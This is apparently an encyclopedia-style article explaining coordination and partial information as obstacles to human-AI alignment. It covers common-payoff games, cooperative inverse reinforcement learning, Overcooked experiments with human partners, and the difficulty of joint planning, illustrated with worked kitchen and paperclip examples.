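# Coordination and partial information as obstacles to aligning an agent's goals with a human's

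## What coordination and partial information mean

AI alignment is the study of how to make an artificial agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, do what people intend. Some alignment theory studies an agent that works with a person on a shared task, where two obstacles arise even if the agent aims only to benefit the person. The first is coordination, the difficulty of choosing actions that fit together. The second is partial information, which means that each knows only part of what the other wants, sees and does.

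A person and a kitchen robot making coffee can face both problems. They have ten minutes before she leaves for work, so one has to grind the beans while the other heats the water. If both grind beans, they have failed to coordinate, and they end up with no hot water even though they have the same goal. The robot may also have only partial information about what she wants, such as not knowing whether she would prefer coffee or tea. If it guesses wrong, they can divide the work perfectly and still make a drink she doesn't want.

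### Several good plans

Suppose the robot knows for certain that she wants coffee. Both get 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail, and they choose their jobs at the same time.

| | Robot grinds | Robot heats water |
|---|---|---|
| Person grinds | 0 | 1 |
| Person heats water | 1 | 0 |

Game theorists call this a common-payoff game, meaning that all players receive the same payoff and their interests don't conflict. A policy is a rule that determines what a party does given everything it has seen so far, for example "if she cleaned the grinder last night, heat the water; otherwise grind". A joint plan is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the agent, judged by the outcome they produce together. "She grinds, the robot heats the water" is a joint plan worth 1, and so is the reverse. Both are equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own policy. If the robot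 switched to grinding while she was grinding, it would spoil the coffee.

The two best plans have equal payoffs, so even a robot with a perfect model of her preferences and unlimited computing power could not calculate from the payoffs which one she is about to follow. If she and the robot each pick a job by tossing a coin, they get coffee half of the time. Tossing coins is also an equilibrium, because every choice has an expected payoff of ½ against a partner who tosses a fair coin. Reaching an equilibrium therefore does not guarantee a good result.

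Something outside the payoffs, such as a habit or a spoken word, has to break the tie. A convention is one of several workable joint plans, and it works only because both sides follow it. A familiar example is which side of the road people drive on, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists among the things a self-driving car has to learn about the place where it drives. Speech and gesture help only when both sides attach the same meaning to them. The paper also gives the example of a police officer who waves a car through a junction. The wave settles who goes first if the car's software interprets it correctly.

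Finding a best plan does not ensure that a human and a robot will follow the same one. This problem appears in one of the main formal models of alignment, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) presented in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They showed how to compute a pair of policies that earns the human and the robot the highest expected reward. They added that this does not solve the game, since a real system must also deal with coordination problems and uncertainty about its partner's strategy. They left the question of how to choose among several optimal pairs to future work.

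### Unknown wants

There is no coordination problem if she is in the shower and the robot has time for everything. The robot then only has to decide whether to make coffee or tea.

Her wish is private information, meaning that one party knows it and the other does not. The robot starts from a prior, the probabilities it assigns before considering some evidence. After many mornings, that prior might be 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. With a payoff of 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one, coffee has an expected value of 0.7 and tea 0.3. The robot's best choice is therefore coffee, but it will be wrong on three mornings in ten because it doesn't know her wish, however well it makes the drinks.

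Evidence can change it. Say that she takes milk out of the fridge before her shower on 80% of tea mornings and on 20% of coffee mornings. When the robot finds milk on the counter, Bayes' rule gives its posterior, the probabilities after it has taken the evidence into account:

P(tea | milk) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Tea is now the better choice. Over many mornings, a robot that uses this clue makes the right drink 80% of the time instead of 70%. The remaining errors come from mornings when she departs from her usual habit with the milk.

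The robot may also have private information. For instance, it may have found that the kettle is broken while the human still expects hot water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simpler model in which both parties see the state of the world and each other's actions, and only the human's knowledge of the reward is private.

The two obstacles interact once the person acts with the robot in mind. If she knows that it looks for the milk, she can put the milk out on every tea morning and no coffee morning, and the robot will always make the right drink. The opposite code, milk for coffee, would work equally well. But if she uses one code while the robot assumes the other, every drink is wrong, which is worse than if the robot ignored the milk. Her effort to supply the missing information creates a new choice between equally good joint plans. The optimal pair that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues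 compute leaves out this difficulty, because it is the best the human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns what she wants.

### One principal or several

The kitchen robot has a single principal, the person it acts for. Dafoe and colleagues use "vertical" for coordination between a machine and its principal, and "horizontal" for coordination among several principals whose preferences all count. They class alignment as vertical. Cooperative AI, the field they propose, takes everyone's basic preferences as given and is mainly about horizontal coordination.

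Horizontal problems involve difficulties that the coffee game lacks. In one traffic example from Dafoe and colleagues, a driver needs to cross several busy lanes, and a second driver would make room if she could be sure that the first would keep moving and not stay in front of her. Both could gain, but the second driver has to rely on a promise that the first has some reason to break. Bargaining and credible commitment matter here because interests partly conflict. When alignment succeeds, by contrast, human and machine have what Dafoe and colleagues call pure common interest, meaning that any rise in one party's payoff goes with a rise in the other's. (A common-payoff game is the special case in which the payoffs are identical.) They describe this as an edge case among cooperation problems, but the two obstacles are easiest to study in it because neither party has a motive to bluff.

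Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly distinguished machines from employees. An employee has her own desires, so an employer has to design incentives for her. They argued that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the information gap between principal and agent, because designers who could state the correct reward function could program it in. This strong claim assumes that designers can install any goal they can write down. Even if they can, a robot with exactly the right goal may still go to the grinder at the same moment as the person.

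### Nayebi's two features

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (February 2025) that several well-known approaches to alignment rest on a common framework with two features, coordination and partial information. Partial information, as he uses the term, includes some uncertainty about the current objective.

- In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They narrow their dispute until what remains is small enough for a human judge to check.
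- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs of the kind that they preferred, usually with the help of a second model that predicts their ratings.
- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a game in which human and robot both receive the human's reward, though only the human knows at the start what that reward is. The robot learns about it from the human's behaviour while the two act together.

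All three clearly involve partial information. The judge of a debate cannot check everything the debaters can compute, the model in RLHF must infer what people want from ratings alone, and CIRL is defined as a game of partial information.

Coordination fits these methods less evenly. CIRL involves coordination in the full sense, since two parties choose actions whose payoff depends on the combination. Debaters in a zero-sum game share no payoff, and Dafoe and colleagues identify pure conflict as the only setting where cooperation is impossible. Nayebi includes debate in his framework by treating the two debaters as the parties and requiring that they end in exact agreement, without assuming that they began with the same prior. On RLHF, the 2025 version contains only the statement that coordination lies at its heart. A rater who marks one answer as better than another gives the model information,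 but she is not usually choosing her half of a joint plan. So for debate and RLHF, "coordination" has to mean something looser, roughly that one party's position shifts in response to another's.

The version that AAAI published a year later omits the sentence about two features. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, instead names "iterative reasoning, mutual updating, common knowledge" and convergence as the shared foundations, which is closer to what his theorems cover. A diagram in the same version supplies the missing account of RLHF. The parties are human raters and AI systems, the messages are pairwise preferences and safety flags, and the objectives to agree on include helpfulness, honesty and privacy.

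In both versions Nayebi treats alignment as a question of how much parties must communicate to agree. The method comes from communication complexity, a branch of computer science that studies how many messages or bits parties must exchange to answer a question when each has part of the relevant information. In his setting, people and AI systems send one another messages, such as their current estimates of an objective, until their expected values for every objective lie within a fixed tolerance of each other with high probability. He assumes the parties are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi defends this idealisation as a best case, because if even these parties need a lot of communication to agree, agreement can only be harder for limited parties with noisy channels or parties who misreport on purpose.

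The parties in this framework may include several people, but it covers horizontal coordination only in part. All parties estimate the same function for each objective, so an additional person adds another estimate to reconcile but no separate payoff to bargain over.

### What agreement can mean

Two parties can agree in at least three senses. They can hold the same beliefs, meaning they assign the same probabilities to the same states of the world. For example, a person and a robot might both think there is a 60% chance of milk in the fridge. They can value outcomes alike, as when both prefer that the person have tea this morning rather than coffee. Or they can choose and act on the same plan, such as one in which the person grinds the coffee and the robot heats the water.

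The second sense needs care because a robot that copied a human's reward function as its own would want coffee for itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out in their own coffee example. They wanted a robot that places a high value on the human having her coffee.

None of the three kinds of agreement guarantees another. A robot whose payoff is the electricity it saves can share all her beliefs about the kitchen and still leave the kettle cold. On a morning when she wants iced coffee, she and the robot will choose the same plan for different reasons, and their agreement will last until she next wants a hot drink. The pair who met at the grinder had the same beliefs about the kitchen and valued the result in the same way, but they did not agree on a plan.

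Nayebi's criterion requires agreement on an expected value, which combines probabilities with payoffs and so matches none of the three exactly. Suppose strong coffee is worth 1, weak coffee ½ and no coffee 0. She is certain the coffee will be weak, so her expected value is ½. The robot thinks strong coffee and no coffee are equally likely, so its expected value is also ½. Their expected values agree even though they assign different probabilities to every outcome.

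The framework takes the valuation of outcomes as given. The parties estimate a common function, which Nayebi describes as one the human already prefers, and they exchange messages to bring their estimates together.

Agreement on a plan is harder to fit into Nayebi's framework. He notes that the framework can cover agreement on optimal actions if the function is an indicator, equal to 1 for an optimal action and 0 for any other. This works when there is a single best choice. In the coffee game, however, the indicator equals 1 for both good plans, so the person and the robot can agree completely on its values without having settled who grinds. A function that marked only one of the two plans as optimal would remove the tie, but whoever wrote it would have chosen the plan before the first message.

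## Why a human and an agent need the same joint plan

When a person and a robot follow halves of different joint plans, the loss can be especially large if the robot has to learn from her actions what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a small game in which this loss can be calculated.

### The paperclip-and-staple game

A human and a robot make office supplies. To the human, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Only she knows θ. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each receives a reward equal to the total value to her of everything they made.

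She can make only two items, so her choice matters mainly for what it tells the robot. In the most obvious code, two paperclips mean "make paperclips", two staples mean "make staples", and one of each means "make both". The totals are then:

| She makes | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

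Her best choice is the row with the highest total. Two paperclips beat one of each when 92θ is more than 51, meaning θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). Two staples beat one of each when θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). Between these thresholds, she makes one of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the same thresholds.

The robot has no reason to depart from the code either. If the human makes two paperclips, θ must lie between 51/92 and 1. Its average is about 0.777, so ninety paperclips are worth about 70 on average, against 50 for the mixed batch. If she makes one of each, θ averages ½, so 90 items of one kind are worth 45 and the mixed batch is again worth 50. The two policies therefore form an equilibrium.

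The average payoff comes from integrating over θ. The paperclip and staple ranges contribute equally, and the middle range has a width of 10/92:

2 × ∫ 92θ dθ (from 51/92 to 1) + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 63.73 + 5.54 = 69.27

If the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be 69.28. Her one choice among only three options removes almost all of the loss caused by the robot not knowing θ.

As with the milk on the counter, the opposite code also works, though here it scores slightly lower. She makes two staples when she wants paperclips and two paperclips when she wants staples, and the robot knows to read her this way. When she wants paperclips, the total is 2(1 − θ) + 90θ, or 2 + 88θ, which exceeds 51 when θ is above 49/88. By symmetry, she asks for staples when θ is below 39/88. The average is about 68.28. The pair loses about one point because she makes two items of the kind she values less. This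 is also an equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing codes alone.

Now suppose that she uses the first code and the robot reads her by the second. At θ = 0.9 she makes two paperclips, worth 1.8, and the robot responds with 90 staples, worth 9. They get 10.8 instead of 82.8. Over all values of θ, the average is:

2 × ∫ (90 − 88θ) dθ (from 51/92 to 1) + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 19.26 + 5.54 = 24.80

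| Her policy | Robot's policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First code | First code | 69.27 |
| Reversed code | Reversed code | 68.28 |
| First code | Reversed code | 24.80 |
| Reversed code | First code | 23.87 |
| Makes two of what she prefers | Always makes 50 of each | 51.50 |

A robot that ignored the human's signals would earn more than twice as much as one that read them the wrong way round. Yet even when the robot misreads her, both care only about her valuation, and each follows the best policy for a partner using the code it has in mind. Shared preferences and individually sensible policies are not enough, because the payoff depends on whether the two policies belong to the same plan. If the robot knows she uses one of the two codes but not which one, it should try to read her signals only if it is at least about 60% sure of one of them. Otherwise it does better to make 50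 of each.

### How a pair settles on a convention

The first code is what game theorists call a focal point, an option that stands out so that each party expects the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea. The first code stands out because it yields a slightly higher reward and because making paperclips is a more natural way to ask for paperclips than making staples. Even a person who forgot about the robot and made two of whatever she preferred would follow nearly the same code. If the robot read her choice correctly, their reward would average 69.00.

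The mismatch is therefore unlikely in this game. But many choices in shared work have no such clue, including the choice between the two equally good ways to divide the coffee-making.

Precedent can help a person and an agent settle on the same plan. If a person ground the beans yesterday while the robot heated the water, both have a reason to expect the same today. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) includes a study in which pairs of people played a cooking game repeatedly, and their scores rose as they built shared strategies from scratch. In a companion study with an AI partner, scores stayed level, although people increasingly took over the delivery of finished dishes from the AI. Precedent helps a pair only if at least one of them changes its behaviour in response to what happened before. If the agent has a fixed policy and no memory of earlier games, the person has to do all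 the adjusting.

The parties can also talk before they act, which is the quickest method if they already share a language. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car could communicate well enough with a different brand of car to drive in a tight convoy. Each manufacturer might have a good set of signals that the other's software can't interpret.

### Why agents trained with copies surprise people

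An agent can learn a game through self-play, in which it plays repeatedly with or against copies of itself. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In a cooperative game set in a kitchen, if one copy happens to go clockwise a little more often, going clockwise becomes slightly more rewarding for its partner. The partner is the same agent, so this small accident can grow into a fixed habit. The agent never has to learn that going anticlockwise would also have worked, because it never meets a partner that does so.

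Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this success need not carry over to cooperation. In a zero-sum game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only gain when a human opponent makes a mistake. In the paper's example, the agent expects a reward of 3 and gets 7. In a common-payoff game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner depends on the human to do her part. In the cooperative example, the agent chooses a branch where it expects 8, but the human makes the wrong move and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

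Carroll and colleagues also cite agents that learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another limited hints. These agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was safe to play. The code worked between the agents, but no person would immediately understand it.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, observed the same arbitrariness in agents that had trained separately, each with copies of itself. When placed at the bottom left corner of a ring-shaped kitchen with an onion in hand, some agents preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. All of them had learned to maximise the same reward with the same method, and their training runs differed only in their random starting conditions.

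### Experiments with human partners

To measure the problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. The game has five kitchen layouts, which pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to travel around a loop without blocking each other, and in Forced Coordination, neither can deliver a soup alone.

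The researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen and trained a model to imitate the players. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this imitation model as its partner. They compared it with a self-play agent and an agent trained within a population of other AI agents. In simulation, each of these two agents scored very well when paired with itself but far worse when paired with a second imitation model that stood in for a human. Both struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people.

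Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent that had trained with a human model scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). The gap was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggested this was because real people, unlike the imitation model, could work out an agent's odd habits and adapt to them.

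Those habits included going around the ring in only one direction, so the agents bumped into people repeatedly until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and would wait there for a soup while the person was busy filling the bottom one. The agent with human training used both pots and tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions. Such collisions and idle waiting are to be expected when two players follow halves of different plans.

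The experiment did not establish why training with the imitation model helped. The model behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations without teaching it anything specific about people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the population agent and the planning agents should also have coped with unfamiliar situations but still did badly. They did suggest that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating.

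Later researchers tried to prepare agents for several conventions without recording people first. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) trained one agent to handle a deliberately varied set of conventions and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Of their four agents, only this one beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). When the conventions called for different moves, the ordinary self-play convention worked well half of the time, and the agent needed the other conventions for the rest.

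Training an agent with varied but efficient partners does not prepare it for everything a person may want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice and tomato soup takes many extra moves. An agent whose training partners all make onion soup can spoil the plan of a person who dislikes onions and is making tomato soup, because it recognises neither her preference nor the plan that follows from it.

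Earlier research had found that a self-play agent coordinated better with new partners if it trained across many kitchens. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds in a simpler game, where two agents earn a reward only if both reach the same one of two locations and stay there. The agent trained across many layouts did well when the locations moved but worse with an unfamiliar partner, so varied layouts alone had not stopped it from forming a private convention.

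Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), varies both partners and layouts. It first trains several self-play agents across many randomly generated kitchens. A new agent then trains with all of them, including less skilful versions saved early in training. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate, to some extent, what its partner will do. In the two-location game, with a new partner and a new layout, the CECP agent scored about twice as much as the agent trained on varied layouts alone.

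Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people online and assigned each to one of two *Overcooked* kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one game of 200 time steps with each of six types of agent, in random order. CECP had a significantly higher average score than all five other agents, and people rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Four of the other agents had trained in the test kitchens, but CECP had not.

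CECP worked best with people, probably in large part because it trained in a variety of kitchens. A wider range of training partners does not seem to explain the result. The researchers measured how much the agents in each training population differed in what they did in the same situation, and CECP's partners differed least. They scored 0.245 in Coordination Ring, compared with 0.384 to 0.456 for three rival populations, and 0.334 in Counter Circuit, compared with 0.366 to 0.493. Prediction also helped, since removing it lowered CECP's scores with other AI agents.

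CECP also appears to learn to estimate how skilled its partner is. For human partners, the estimate in its internal state loosely matched the experience they reported. This estimate can change CECP's half of the plan. In one situation, a nearby pot holds one onion and a farther pot holds two. With a skilled partner, CECP puts its onion in the nearer pot and relies on the partner to add the last one. With a weak partner, it walks to the fuller pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. Zhang and colleagues caution that the estimate captures general skill and not the partner's specific intentions. It is therefore more useful for deciding how much to rely on a partner than for predicting the partner's next move.

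Other recent studies also find that agents can be made easier to work with. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played 60-second games in five kitchens. An agent trained with varied, imperfect partners scored better than the agents it was compared with (p < 0.001) and had fewer physical conflicts with people. Scores with people were still generally lower than scores between AI agents, which the study attributes to differences in people's experience of the game.

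The studies use different rival methods, kitchens and game lengths, so a ranking from one may not hold in another, and it is hard to say which method is best overall. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) had 40 people play six rounds in two difficult kitchens, one of which was not among the original five. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested 30 people in three kitchens, some of them in teams of two people and one AI agent.

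*Overcooked* also isolates coordination from partial information. Both players can see the entire kitchen, so, as *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes, any difficulty comes from the partner's behaviour and not from hidden parts of the state. The players also usually know that their shared aim is to deliver soup. Even under these conditions, agents that played very well with copies of themselves did badly with people. Good results in the game show progress on conventions, but they are little evidence of how well an agent would do if it also had to discover what a person wants or has seen.

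### Why planning for two is harder than planning for one

When the parties see different things, even finding a good joint plan can be very difficult. Suppose a person is at the shop while the robot is in the kitchen, and they can't contact each other. She can see whether the shop has fresh milk, and the robot can see how much is left in the fridge. Her best choice depends on what the robot will do for each amount it might find, and the robot's best choice depends on whether she will buy milk, which depends on what she finds at the shop.

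Each party has to act the same way in all situations that look the same to it, so the pair can't choose the best actions for each combination of observations separately, as a single planner who received both observations could. Changing how the robot responds to an empty fridge may change what the human should do at the shop, even on days when the fridge turns out to be full, so planning for the pair requires comparing whole policies.

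The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of choices. Suppose each party chooses between two actions five times and receives one of two possible observations between choices. Each party then has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible histories to plan for, which gives 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion. There are 2⁶² pairs of policies, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. A single planner may also have a vast number of policies, but it can work backwards from the last step and choose the best action for each history separately.

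The two-party problem is formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which several parties share a payoff but act on separate observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in 2000 that finding an optimal joint plan for a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with only two parties. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Here, the question is whether some joint plan reaches a given expected payoff. A NEXP-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that general algorithms for Dec-POMDPs take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

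This worst-case result implies that no algorithm can solve every such problem quickly, but many individual problems are easy. Anyone can solve the coffee game, for example, by looking at its four outcomes. Some broad classes of problem are also easier. In the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, only the human's goal is private information, so they can reduce the search for an optimal pair of policies to a planning problem for one agent. The theorem also concerns optimal plans, whereas people who cook together are usually content with any plan that produces dinner.

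The theorem also doesn't explain the failures in *Overcooked*, because it concerns the work of finding a plan that both parties will then carry out. Carroll and colleagues tested an agent that computed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored better than the agents that had learned through self-play. Paired with the human stand-in, it scored much lower, largely because it planned for a partner who moved with perfect efficiency, an error that more computing power would not have corrected. Its performance improved when the researchers gave it an exact model of the stand-in, but with a slightly wrong model it got stuck in loops and could do much worse.

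### Sending part of a plan

One party can avoid a mismatch by announcing its plan. But a complete plan leaves no freedom for the other party, even where that party's choices would do no harm. In *From Abstractions to "Natural Languages" for Coordinating Planning Agents*, Zhang and Wang (2019) studied a compromise in which one agent sends the other a plan sketch, a partial description that rules out conflicts and leaves the other details open.

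In this setting, two software agents have to complete a task together in as few steps as possible. Both know the surroundings, the goal and what the other can do. Each has private preferences among the fastest plans, and both must commit to a plan before they start. One agent, the speaker, sends the other, the listener, a sketch of the plans it prefers. The listener then chooses a plan that fits the sketch and, if possible, its own preferences.

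Their main example has three connected rooms. Say that agent A is in room 1, agent B is in room 2, and they want to change places. They may not be in the same room at the same time or pass each other directly. The fastest solution takes two steps, and one of them has to go through room 3:

- If B goes through room 3, A can move to room 2 at once and wait there, or wait first and then move.
- If A goes through room 3, B has the same two options for reaching room 1.

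There are therefore four fastest plans. If both agents plan for B to go through room 3, it doesn't matter whether they have the same timing in mind for A. If each plans to go through room 3 itself, they collide there. If each expects the other to go round, they block each other's way or try to swap places directly. Zhang and Wang call this situation required coordination, where two plans both work but combining one agent's half of the first with the other agent's half of the second would fail.

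A useful sketch only has to distinguish between plans that conflict. For example, "B goes through room 3" is enough, and it leaves A free to choose when to move. Zhang and Wang define a coordination language as one that can describe every optimal plan and in which any plans that fit the same sentence can be mixed safely. Their method builds such a language automatically by grouping the possible positions of the two agents and treating each group as a word.

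Finding the smallest vocabulary that works is also NEXP-complete for the simple kind of language the researchers studied, but they still found a language that was good enough to use. In their tests, an exact search took 26 seconds to find a three-word vocabulary on a two-by-two grid, and found no answer within an hour on any of the larger open grids. An approximate method took 0.1 seconds on the smallest grid, though its vocabulary had eight words. On a three-by-five grid with a blocked centre, it found a three-word vocabulary in a little over two minutes.

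They compared sketches with complete plans in 956 tasks on that larger grid. Sketches were 27.3% shorter on average and left the listener about 12 plans to choose from instead of one. The listener also had less planning to do, because it could ignore any route that didn't fit the sketch.

The method requires both agents to know the language beforehand, so their agreement on a plan depends on an earlier agreement about words. A person and a household robot could use ordinary speech. If the person said "I'll grind the beans," that would prevent the collision at the grinder and leave the robot free to choose a kettle. But people don't always know or say what they are about to do, and they change their minds halfway through. Zhang and Wang's agents must commit before the first step, whereas the agent Carroll and colleagues trained with a human model could wait to see which way a person carried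 her onions and then follow the same route.

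## Assistance games: learning the goal while acting together

An assistance game is a model of a robot that works with a person while it learns what she wants. CIRL, the 2016 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, was the first version to treat the human as a full player. In 2014, Fern and colleagues had studied assistants that infer a hidden goal, but they modelled the human as part of the assistant's environment, so she could not choose actions to teach the assistant her goal.

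### The parts of the game

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a cooking task that illustrates every part of the definition. A person and a robot make either a sandwich, which takes one unit of meat and two of bread, or tomato soup, which takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The person can't tell the robot which meal she wants. At each step, each of them either prepares one unit of an ingredient or waits.

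| Part of a CIRL game | Symbol | In the cooking task |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| The human's actions | Aᴴ | Prepare meat, bread or tomatoes, or wait |
| The robot's actions | Aᴿ | The same four |
| Transitions | T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions |
| Reward parameters | Θ | Sandwich or soup |
| Reward | R | 1 for completing the meal she wants, otherwise 0 |
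| Prior | P₀ | Nothing is ready, and each meal has a probability of ½ |
| Discount factor | γ | A number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less |

The human's reward parameter, θ, stays the same throughout the game, and only she sees it. Both players see the state and each other's actions, and both know the prior. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a meal two steps away is worth 0.81 of its full value. The best joint plan has the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

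The human and the robot share a reward, and a better-informed robot earns more of it. The human therefore gains from teaching and the robot from learning, though neither has teaching or learning as a separate aim.

### One round

In the first step, the robot prepares meat, which both meals need, while the human makes her own choice. Suppose she acts as if she were cooking alone and picks at random among the ingredients of her meal. She then chooses bread with a probability of ½ if she wants a sandwich and ⅓ if she wants soup. If the robot sees her prepare bread, Bayes' rule gives:

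P(sandwich | bread) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ⅓) = 0.6

The robot now has to act on this belief. Adding more bread would complete the sandwich but spoil the soup. The robot could also wait for another clue, but that would lose a step. After it acts, the human and the robot both see the new state, and the next round begins.

The probabilities ½ and ⅓ come from an assumption about her policy. If she chose her actions differently, the robot would have to draw a different conclusion from the same piece of bread. The robot's half of the joint plan therefore depends on hers, and hers depends on what the robot will do when it sees the bread.

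### Planning as a single coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handled this mutual dependence by imagining a coordinator that directs both players, an idea they took from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013). The coordinator sees the state and both players' actions but not θ. At each step it gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "prepare tomatoes for soup, wait for a sandwich". The human applies the rule to the meal she wants. Because the coordinator chose the rule, it knows what her action reveals about θ. In this example, if she waits, the probability that she wants a sandwich rises from ½ to 1.

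The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision-maker sees only part of the state and plans using its belief about the rest. Here the hidden part is θ. The coordinator can make its next decision optimally from the visible state and its belief about θ, without remembering how it arrived at that belief. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

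In general two-party planning, a coordinator would also have to track every possible history of private observations. In CIRL, the human's only private information is θ, which she learns before the first step, and the robot has none. The number of hidden states is therefore only the number of visible states multiplied by the number of possible θs.

The coordinator can still have too many choices. With four actions and two meals, there are 4² = 16 rules for the human, and combining each with the robot's four actions gives 64 options per step. With six meals, there are 16,384 options. Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the rules by planning backwards from the last step. When their method considers an earlier step, it already has the robot's intended response to each human action, so it can calculate the human's best action for each θ directly and search only over the robot's actions.

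They compared the two methods on cooking tasks with two ingredients. With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes, while theirs solved a six-recipe task in 0.31 seconds. Their method also works for a human who makes mistakes, provided that the planner is given the probability that she takes each action, based on the action's value to her.

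The reduction makes strong assumptions about the human and the robot. They must share the same prior, because the human chooses her signals based on what she thinks the robot believes. Someone must also compute both policies together, and the human must then follow hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that this amounts to programming both actors, which is infeasible with a person, but they thought the results might help people become better teachers.

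Without a coordinator, the problem from the coffee game returns. Even if the robot knows that the human wants soup, both may prepare the one unit of bread the recipe needs, which spoils the soup.

### Why acting as if alone teaches badly

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older approach that CIRL extends, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. It usually assumes that the person is an expert who pursues her own reward and ignores the observer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way can be a poor joint plan even when the robot expects it. They took a human who demonstrates as if alone, found the robot's best response to her, and then found her best response to that robot. In some games, her best response differs from her original policy, so the original pair of policies is not an equilibrium.

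The paperclip-and-staple game is an example of an assistance game. At θ = 0.49, the human would make two staples if she were alone. Making one paperclip and one staple is worth only 0.02 less to her, and it leads the robot to produce a batch worth 50 instead of 45.9.

They also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task. A human steers a robot around a grid in which some areas are more rewarding than others. The robot infers from this demonstration where the rewards are, then navigates by itself from a random starting point. The "expert" demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstration visited both highly rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that received instructive demonstrations lost significantly less reward through misjudging the goal (p <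 0.0001).

The robot in this experiment ran ordinary IRL, which did not account for the fact that the human was teaching. It learned best when its model of her assumed she was moderately reliable. If the model assumed she acted randomly, the robot learned nothing from her actions. When the model assumed she acted perfectly, many different reward functions predicted the same path, so she could not show the robot which was hers.

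### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots

The robot can learn more if it knows that the human is teaching it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls a human pedagogic if she considers what her actions will lead the robot to believe. A pragmatic robot expects this and interprets her actions accordingly, much as a listener works out why a speaker chose one phrase over another.

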